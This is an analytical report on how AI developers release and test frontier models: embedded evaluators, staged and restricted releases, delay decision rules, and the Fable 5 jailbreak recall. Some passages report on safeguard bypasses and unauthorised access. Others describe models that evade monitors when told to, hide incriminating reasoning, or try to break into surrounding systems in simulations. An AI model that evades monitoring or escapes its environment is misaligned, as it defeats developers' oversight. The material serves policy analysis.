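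Disclosure ledgers such as Anthropic's let outsiders check a claim later. To work well, a ledger would have to include every finding before anyone reviews it and give a reason for each withdrawal, which Anthropic's does not do. Ledgers also suit software better than biology, because a description of a software flaw is harmless once maintainers have fixed the flaw, and no similar fix would make a recipe for a pathogen safe to publish.

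### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compared this arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admitted that the comparison was imperfect. A major difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may publish.

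The two companies have since agreed very different terms.

| Evaluator | Task and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
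| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for models that covertly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Controls its own report, but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
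| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that even METR cannot see Anthropic's customer data, legally privileged material or model designs. METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards).

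Anthropic has largely kept its promise in METR's case, but OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the programme fell short of the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

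Employees also have to feel able to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an evaluator. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

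METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is an example of what deep access can produce. Anthropic had arranged the work before the September pledge. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with internal data on unreleased models and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Readers learn this conclusion but not most of the reasons for it, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

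Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would make the risks worse (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His argument is reasonable, and it would apply even more strongly to details that could help someone build a weapon. Readers of a redacted report are trusting METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed important evidence and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), took no payment for the work.

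Most of the embedded work concerns what models do by themselves. This focus follows from the summer's incidents, but it means claims about misuse get less scrutiny. Accenture's work at Anthropic includes testing safeguards, though its access and publication rights were more limited than METR's in October. SecureBio, the evaluator with the most relevant expertise on biological misuse, had the weakest right to publish. Anthropic said it would consider extending SecureBio's rights after the review then under way, and by the end of November it described SecureBio's access as employee-like. If SecureBio still needs approval to publish, its praise for Anthropic's safeguards would be weaker evidence than the same praise from METR.

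## What staged and restricted releases achieve

A developer can give outsiders time to check a model by releasing it in steps or to selected users first. The delay can also reduce harm directly, because it lets defenders repair weaknesses, the developer build better safeguards, and observers learn from limited use. But this benefit lasts only until attackers get the same ability elsewhere.

### How a delay reduces harm

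Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer gives it only to defenders for four months, after which attackers can download an equally capable model from somebody else. Maintainers fix 100 flaws a month, and users install the fixes at once. The table shows how many flaws defenders fix before attackers can find them too, and how that number changes if one assumption is different.

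| Hypothetical case | Flaws closed in time |
|---|---|
| As described | 400 |
| The developer withholds the model for eight months | 400 |
| Maintainers fix 200 flaws a month | 800 |
| Users take two months to install each fix | 200 |
| Attackers get into the restricted model after one month | 100 |

The longer delay achieves nothing because attackers no longer need this developer's model after the fourth month. Faster repairs help a great deal. A single leak can undo most of the benefit.

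This kind of repair works best for software. No similar fix protects voters from persuasion, and developing a vaccine takes much longer than updating software. For those dangers, a delay helps mainly by giving the developer time to improve its safeguards, which don't protect against people who use another company's model.

What observers learn depends on who gets early access. Banks and software companies can show how well a model finds flaws, but not what criminals would do with it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests letting a neutral board choose the early users. It argues that this would reveal a wider range of uses and make auditors less worried about losing access for publishing unflattering results.

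The forum post *Staged release* points out that the term "staged release" has become vaguer since 2019, when it meant publishing a weaker model before the full one. Developers now mostly sell hosted models, so they can also start with fewer users or fewer functions. This newer kind of staging is easier to reverse because the developer keeps the weights.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI published the weights of its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, says that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

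| Date in 2019 | Size (parameters) | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Early results from research partners, and a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector |

The sample texts let outsiders study what the largest model wrote without access to it. Four institutions also analysed the model itself while it was unreleased. Cornell University studied whether people believed its texts, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect text it had written.

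The partners found that people could easily believe text written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result does not measure how credible the model's typical output is.

By November, researchers at Cornell had compared how credible readers found text from different sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small last gain made it more inclined to publish the full model. That gain was small partly because OpenAI had already raised the baseline by publishing the 774-million version. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version available in May, more than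 four times its gain over the 774-million version. The score also doesn't measure quantity, although cheap text in bulk was a large part of the original worry.

The new detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's texts. OpenAI did not think this was accurate enough for the detector to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a practical system might need 99.9 per cent or more. If, for example, 10,000 of a million articles were written by a machine, a detector that correctly classified 95 per cent of both human and machine articles would catch 9,500 of the machine's articles but also wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. Only about one flag in six would be correct. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about nine in ten flags would be correct. OpenAI also acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

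The Middlebury researchers showed that someone could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism or anarchism. OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it added that it could not be aware of every threat.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Several developers followed OpenAI in holding models back. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of their news generator, GROVER. But other developers released larger language models between August and November, and by then OpenAI's staged release no longer offered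 much protection. OpenAI said it kept to its plan in order to give the community a test case of a full staged release.

GPT-2 is not known to have caused a disaster. This is consistent with the fear having been unfounded, with the delay having been harmless, and with the delay having prevented some harm by giving people time to prepare. The first two can both be true, since a precaution against a small danger may still do little harm. People could build on the smaller versions in the meantime, and within months one developer had made a tool for completing computer code. We would expect a quiet period before November 2019 in all three cases, so it isn't evidence for one over the others.

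The apparent lack of serious harm since GPT-2's full release is evidence against the strongest fears. It is weaker evidence about whether delaying the release was a good decision in February 2019, because OpenAI did not have this evidence at the time. To measure what the delay achieved, we would have needed to compare GPT-2 with a similar model released in full from the start.

### Project Glasswing as a release

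Anthropic staged its Mythos Preview programme by user instead of by model size. It gave partners the model's full hacking ability from the start and gave the public none of it. The nearly 50 initial partners included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the security company CrowdStrike, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic invited in June came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026) listed NATO, Samsung and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among them. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that ENISA's terms were apparently still under negotiation. Anthropic was choosing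 organisations whose failure would hurt many others, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters summarised in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) added that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up. They reportedly still had access more than two weeks after the launch. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

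The group had reportedly not used the model for hacking, and nobody reported that it had copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out. But a criminal gang or a spy agency would have had more reason to try the same thing and less reason to talk about it. "Only approved partners have access" describes the developer's rules, and outsiders need separate evidence that those rules keep everyone else out.

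### Repair set the pace

By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14 per cent. Reporting had also fallen behind the search, as Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of the same severity. Before each report, somebody normally had to reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, check for an existing fix and write a description.

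The patch count may be slightly low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But repairs have continued to lag behind reports. Between 22 May and 2 November, the dashboard added about 650 reports a month but only about 100 patches, counting flaws of all severities, though the later totals cover all Claude models.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Anthropic said customers of its Claude Security product had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That model was on general sale, so the repairs did not depend on restricting a model's release. The figure comes from the seller and is not broken down by severity, but it suggests that the number of people available to fix flaws mattered more than having the best model to find them.

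Some individual repairs clearly mattered. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, which protects people even if their banks don't know about Project Glasswing, provided that the makers of their devices pass on the update. But publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong. The automated attacker that Google discovered in November worked this way, so releasing many patches is dangerous for organisations that install them slowly.

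### How long before others catch up

Defenders have to finish these repairs before attackers get a comparable model. Estimates of the time available vary. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that open models lag the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Anthropic warned in June that rival companies could have comparable models in 6 to 12 months, according to The Decoder.

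| Estimate | What it covers | Date it implies for Mythos Preview's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 4 months | Open models, general ability | Early August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 4 to 7 months | Cyber tasks | Early August to early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, 6 to 12 months from June | Rival companies | December 2026 to June 2027 |

The first two dates are counted from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. They assume the usual lag, so they don't establish that any open model had matched Mythos Preview by those dates. If Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, others would need longer to match it.

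At least one rival moved faster than Anthropic estimated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on tests of exploit-building by late May, and on 1 September OpenAI gave its next flagship model the company's highest rating for hacking ability. But a rival's hosted model with good safeguards doesn't end the defenders' advantage the way an open model would. The important lag is the time until attackers can use the ability, which may be longer than the time until a second company has it.

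The shortest estimate is four months, which a maintainer would use up by taking the full 90 days if users then needed another month to update. Anthropic shortened the period further by putting Fable 5 on public sale on 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement. It had written on 22 May that no company had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos Preview. A maintainer told of a flaw on 7 April still had almost four weeks of the 90 days left when Fable 5 went on sale. From then on, protection depended on how well Fable 5's safeguards blocked hacking requests.

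### GPT-6 Astra and the layered release

OpenAI combined the two approaches by selling a limited version of GPT-6 Astra to the public and keeping some functions for approved users. It slowed work on Astra in August, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability.

A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

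OpenAI's main evidence came from its own tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, Astra also built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox when the browser opened a file.

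A model can qualify for the label by succeeding against many protected systems and still fail against the best-protected ones. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that neither Astra, which has the label, nor a later specialist version got past the fully hardened targets in one of OpenAI's own sets of challenges.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws but refuses to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers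 got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its tier for defensive work. A second tier, Daybreak Red, offers specialist models for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems.

Unlike Project Glasswing, this arrangement lets the public use Astra, so only the safeguards separate an ordinary user from most of its hacking ability. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt has an 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the figure leaves out OpenAI's classifiers and its monitoring for suspicious accounts, but it still shows why a high refusal rate alone isn't enough.

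OpenAI has since widened access in steps. On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and exploit flaws, for selected Daybreak Red customers. It plans to extend the model to everyone in that tier, and is opening Astra's defensive functions to more organisations and individual researchers. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI put models with comparable cyber abilities on general sale later that month. Other companies have adopted similar tiers of access. Riley noted that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, and that Anthropic rebuilt its programme for security professionals around three levels of access in October.

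OpenAI's restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, may not be far ahead of the public model, Astra. On ExploitGym, a test of exploit-building, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent and Astra 42.4 per cent. The security laboratory Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. Much of what OpenAI is restricting is therefore permission to use an ability that Astra already has.

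If defenders always get the stronger model first, they don't have to find every flaw, only those that the attackers' model could find. GPT-6 Cyber's first results included 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high in severity, months after Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that Mozilla had released fixes for many of the 81. The earlier repairs were still useful, because attackers who catch up after several months have something like the earlier model, and many of the flaws it could find are gone.

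News reports disagree about the results on Linux. Help Net Security wrote that researchers had developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in its core. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cited a TechCrunch report that the work had covered 948 "potential issues" and cost $1.2 million. Either way, each one cost under $1,300, but few volunteer projects could afford the total without OpenAI's help.

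### What restriction costs

Organisations without access have to defend themselves with weaker tools. Project Glasswing had no British company until it expanded and BT joined, according to Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. Repairs to shared software protect everyone who installs them, but software that only one organisation uses, such as a hospital's own booking system, benefits only if somebody examines it. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to groups that include local governments, community banks and nonprofits, but a small bank would still need somebody to fix the flaws the model finds.

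Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that leading models often refused defenders' requests, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed. These researchers have an interest in fewer limits, but their argument is sound wherever open models are good enough for the attack, because the limits then hinder only the people who obey them.

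Restricting a model also reduces outside checking. GPT-2's staged release allowed more of it than Mythos Preview's restricted release, because anyone could examine the smaller versions of GPT-2 and publish what they found.

Publicity can attract people who want to misuse a model or get into a restricted one. OpenAI's 2019 report linked early online talk of misusing GPT-2 to media coverage of the announcement. The forum users who got into Mythos Preview did so on the day it was announced. Competitors also learn from an announcement that an ability is achievable, which may encourage them to pursue it. It's hard to say how much sooner they catch up as a result, because OpenAI's rivals were already training larger language models in 2019 and would probably have continued anyway.

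Keeping a model inside the company leaves other risks in place, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. OpenAI learned of the attack only about a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). It later tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time and believed they would have prevented the attack, so the models inside the company were less well protected than the public ones. In a later simulation without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

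Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Most of these results come from tests that pushed the model to hide, and in other tests it respected restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company that keeps a model for internal use relies heavily on its own monitoring, and it has to protect the weights from theft for as long as it holds them, whether or not the public has access.

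### When restriction helps

Restricting a release does the most good when the model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. *Staged release* argues that staging is almost unnecessary for the usual small advance, but becomes important once even a small advance could enable a catastrophe. Staging matters even more if a company is bad at assessing risks before release or preventing misuse afterwards. The post judged that models had not yet reached that point, but OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra has since made that judgment out of date for hacking.

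Delaying a release also helps only if somebody uses the time. A developer that withholds a model without giving defenders access or improving its safeguards only postpones the harm. In April, Anthropic had a model that could find flaws far faster than volunteers could fix them, so money for maintainers might have reduced the danger more than another month of secrecy. Anthropic has partly recognised this by backing a project that helps maintainers process bug reports.

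A restricted release must also keep attackers out while including the organisations they would attack. These aims conflict because each new partner brings employees and contractors who might leak access. Developers can sensibly start with the makers of widely used software, because their fixes protect many others, and then, as account security improves, add users whose systems nobody else will examine.

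The developer should say in advance what would end or extend the restriction. In August 2019 OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to publish the full GPT-2. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would release Mythos-level abilities once it had "highly robust safeguards". Without a published test of what counts as robust, outsiders couldn't tell a week later whether Fable 5's safeguards met that standard.

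## Deciding when the evidence is inconclusive

A developer or a government usually has to decide about a release before outsiders have finished checking the claim that the model is dangerous. Waiting for proof is also a decision, because the model is either released or withheld in the meantime. Either choice can be a mistake, since a developer can hold back a model that would have done no serious harm or release one that does.

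### Who pays for each mistake

A developer that holds back a harmless model loses sales, and its customers can't do the work they would have used it for. If the model is good at hacking, some of those customers are defenders, and flaws that the model would have found remain in their software. These losses are hard to see because nobody knows which repairs the defenders would have made.

If the developer releases a model that causes harm, most of that harm falls on people who never dealt with the company. In *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, Regan (2026) quotes the security researcher Olivia Shen, who expects small and medium-sized firms that have spent too little on security to be "sitting ducks" for attackers who use AI.

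A developer bears much of the loss from a delay but only part of the harm from a release, so it will release too readily if it considers only its own losses. An official may be too reluctant to allow a release, because voters will blame an official for an attack that a ban could have stopped, but rarely for a discovery that a ban prevented. A fair calculation includes everyone's losses.

### A rule for when to delay

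Delaying a release is worthwhile if

p × L × e > D

Here p is the probability that the danger claim is true, L is the marginal loss if it is true, e is the share of L that the delay averts, and D is the loss the delay causes.

The rule compares the expected loss from releasing the model now, p × L, with the expected loss from delaying it, which is D plus the harm the delay fails to avert, p × L × (1 − e). Delay has the smaller expected loss if p × L × e is larger than D. Because e already measures whether withholding would help, the last of the five parts of a danger claim, p should cover only the other four.

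Suppose the model would cause a loss of $1 billion if the claim is true, and delaying its release costs $50 million. If the delay averts 30 per cent of the loss, it is worthwhile when the probability p that the claim is true is above 50 ÷ 300, or about 17 per cent. If the delay averts only 5 per cent, it saves at most $50 million, which is no more than it costs, so even a claim that is certainly true doesn't justify it.

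| Loss if the claim is true (L) | Share averted (e) | Cost of delay (D) | Delay pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 50 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | Never |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 10% |

Two people can agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about releasing it. One may expect a rival to publish an equally capable model within weeks, so that withholding this one would prevent little harm. The other may expect defenders to fix most of the flaws before then.

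The inputs are usually guesses, but the rule still shows which guess matters. If every plausible value of p is above the break-even point, more testing won't change the decision. If the plausible range runs from 5 to 40 per cent and the break-even point is 17 per cent, a test that narrows the range may by itself justify a short delay.

### Irreversible releases, unknown losses and false alarms

A developer can switch off a hosted model when it discovers misuse, which limits the loss. If it would notice in time to prevent nine-tenths of the harm, L falls from 1,000 to 100, and a delay that averts 30 per cent of L saves at most 30, which is less than the delay's cost of 50. With open weights, L stays at 1,000 and the break-even point stays at 17 per cent. The same evidence can justify selling a hosted model and withholding its weights. This argument depends on good monitoring, and it fails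 for harms that happen all at once.

For the worst harms, such as an engineered pandemic, nobody can give a credible figure for L. A decision-maker can instead calculate how large L must be to justify a delay. If p is 1 per cent, e is 0.3 and D is $50 million, delay is justified once L exceeds about $16.7 billion. The losses from a pandemic would easily exceed that, so an exact estimate is unnecessary.

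The danger of this method is that a large enough imagined loss justifies withholding any model, however unlikely the loss is. Withholding a model could also lead to a very large loss, because the model might have helped prevent a disaster, for example by speeding up vaccine research. Anyone who claims that a model is too dangerous should therefore at least describe how the harm would happen and offer some evidence for each step. A delay should also have a review date, because uncertainty about a catastrophe may never go away.

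False alarms also do damage, because people take the next warning less seriously. Suppose each false alarm does $50 million of damage in this way. Delay then has an extra expected cost of (1 − p) × $50 million, and the break-even point in the first example rises from 17 to 29 per cent. A developer can reduce this damage by describing its evidence accurately. If it says it is still testing a model and the model turns out to be harmless, it loses less trust than if it had called the model a weapon.

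### Capability thresholds

If a company waits until a model is finished to decide what counts as too dangerous, it will decide when it has the most to gain from a release. Capability thresholds are meant to avoid this by having the developer set, in advance, a level of ability at which it will apply stronger safeguards or limits. The developer then tests each new model against that level. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of policies with such thresholds in 2023, and twelve developers had published one by 2025.

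Crossing a threshold rarely means that the developer must withhold the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes thresholds that trigger closer scrutiny, extra safeguards or both. The safeguards apply if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability and then released it with restrictions. Some developers also set an earlier threshold, which leaves time to prepare before a model reaches the main one. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks.

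*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) objects that the companies set most of these thresholds themselves, although the risks fall on everyone. It calls for governments, academics and civil society to help set them, as they do in other industries that can cause irreversible harm.

A company can also change its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. In the rule's terms, a pause by one company has a low e.

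Anthropic's reason may be sound, but the company could have given the same reason when it made the pledge. A commitment made in advance is useful mainly because it still applies when keeping it becomes difficult, and outsiders now have less reason to expect companies to stick to their voluntary thresholds when that happens. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it did in November when it held up general releases because of its classifiers.

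### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers often justify a precaution by saying that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. This means that their tests no longer show that the model is too weak to be dangerous, though the tests may not have shown that it is strong enough either.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, even though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological weapons. It applied them because it could no longer rule this out. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

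A developer can reasonably add a cheap safeguard against a danger it thinks unlikely, so Newman and colleagues read too much into developers' safeguards when they called them "an implicit admission that the risks are real, imminent, and demand action". If a filter on a narrow set of biological questions costs 2 instead of 50, the break-even point in the first example falls from 17 per cent to under 1 per cent. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models later found no significant benefit for novices, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one, so it didn't show that either precaution was unnecessary.

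When a developer says it can't rule out a danger, readers can ask what test result would have ruled it out and whether anyone ran that test. If no possible result would have been enough, the developer could say the same about any capable model, so the statement provides no information about this one in particular.

Anthropic has since set separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and for novel ones that could do far more damage (CB-2). For CB-1, it relies on classifiers that block dangerous requests. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the models had not crossed CB-2, although it said that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The judgment on CB-2 is a stronger statement than "cannot rule out", because later evidence could contradict it.

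Even so, Anthropic went beyond its earlier biological safeguards. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it was "no longer certain" that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons requests was enough. Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A developer can add safeguards even when it judges that a model is below a threshold.

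### The recall of Fable 5

The US government faced such a decision three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, so the safety of the public release depended on its safeguards.

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Thursday evening, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. At 5.21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order placing both models under export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain.

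The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched off both models for everybody. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

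David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the administration's fullest public account. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports him as saying that officials had asked Amodei to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly". He also thought it inconsistent for Anthropic, which had warned about Mythos, to call a jailbreak minor. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident".

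A source at Anthropic gave Axios a different account, saying the government called at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models. The government cited a "national security threat" but gave no further details, according to the source. An official said the two sides had already talked for hours that morning. Both accounts may be accurate, since the company could have refused to withdraw the model because it thought the evidence was weak. The companies and officials haven't published a record of the calls that would settle the question.

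An Amazon spokesperson confirmed only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps such discussions private. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) cited a Politico source who suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon stood to lose from a ban because it had committed $13 billion to Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, but it also competes with Anthropic for business customers. These conflicting interests are little help in judging whether the finding was serious.

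Anthropic gave its own account the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the finding narrow, saying that it exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt" new releases by all leading developers. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

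Many outside specialists agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had obtained only the kind of help that defenders need every day. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

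The signatories had technical knowledge, but many also worked for companies that use such models or sell security products, and they wanted access restored. It isn't clear how many had read Amazon's report. Moussouris had read it, so her opinion is better evidence about its contents than the number of signatures.

### Could weaker models do the same?

If any attacker could get the same help from another model, the reported bypass added almost nothing to the danger. Anthropic made this argument on 12 June and gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended.

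Fable 5 had identified flaws and, in one case, had also written code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the code. The company said that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also tested whether eight models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration, and said that all eight could.

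The open letter made a similar claim about several other models, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. This support is helpful, but Anthropic did not publish the instructions it gave the models or how many attempts each one needed. Such details can affect the results. When Stanislav Fort gave cheap models the FreeBSD flaw, they succeeded partly because he had already selected the faulty code for them.

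Anthropic's tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. Someone who gets past a safeguard may first try an easy task that weaker models can also do. To show that the bypass was harmless, testers would have to use it to request things that only a Mythos-class model can do, and find that the safeguards still held. Anthropic said that the method "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which leaves open how hard anyone tried to extend it.

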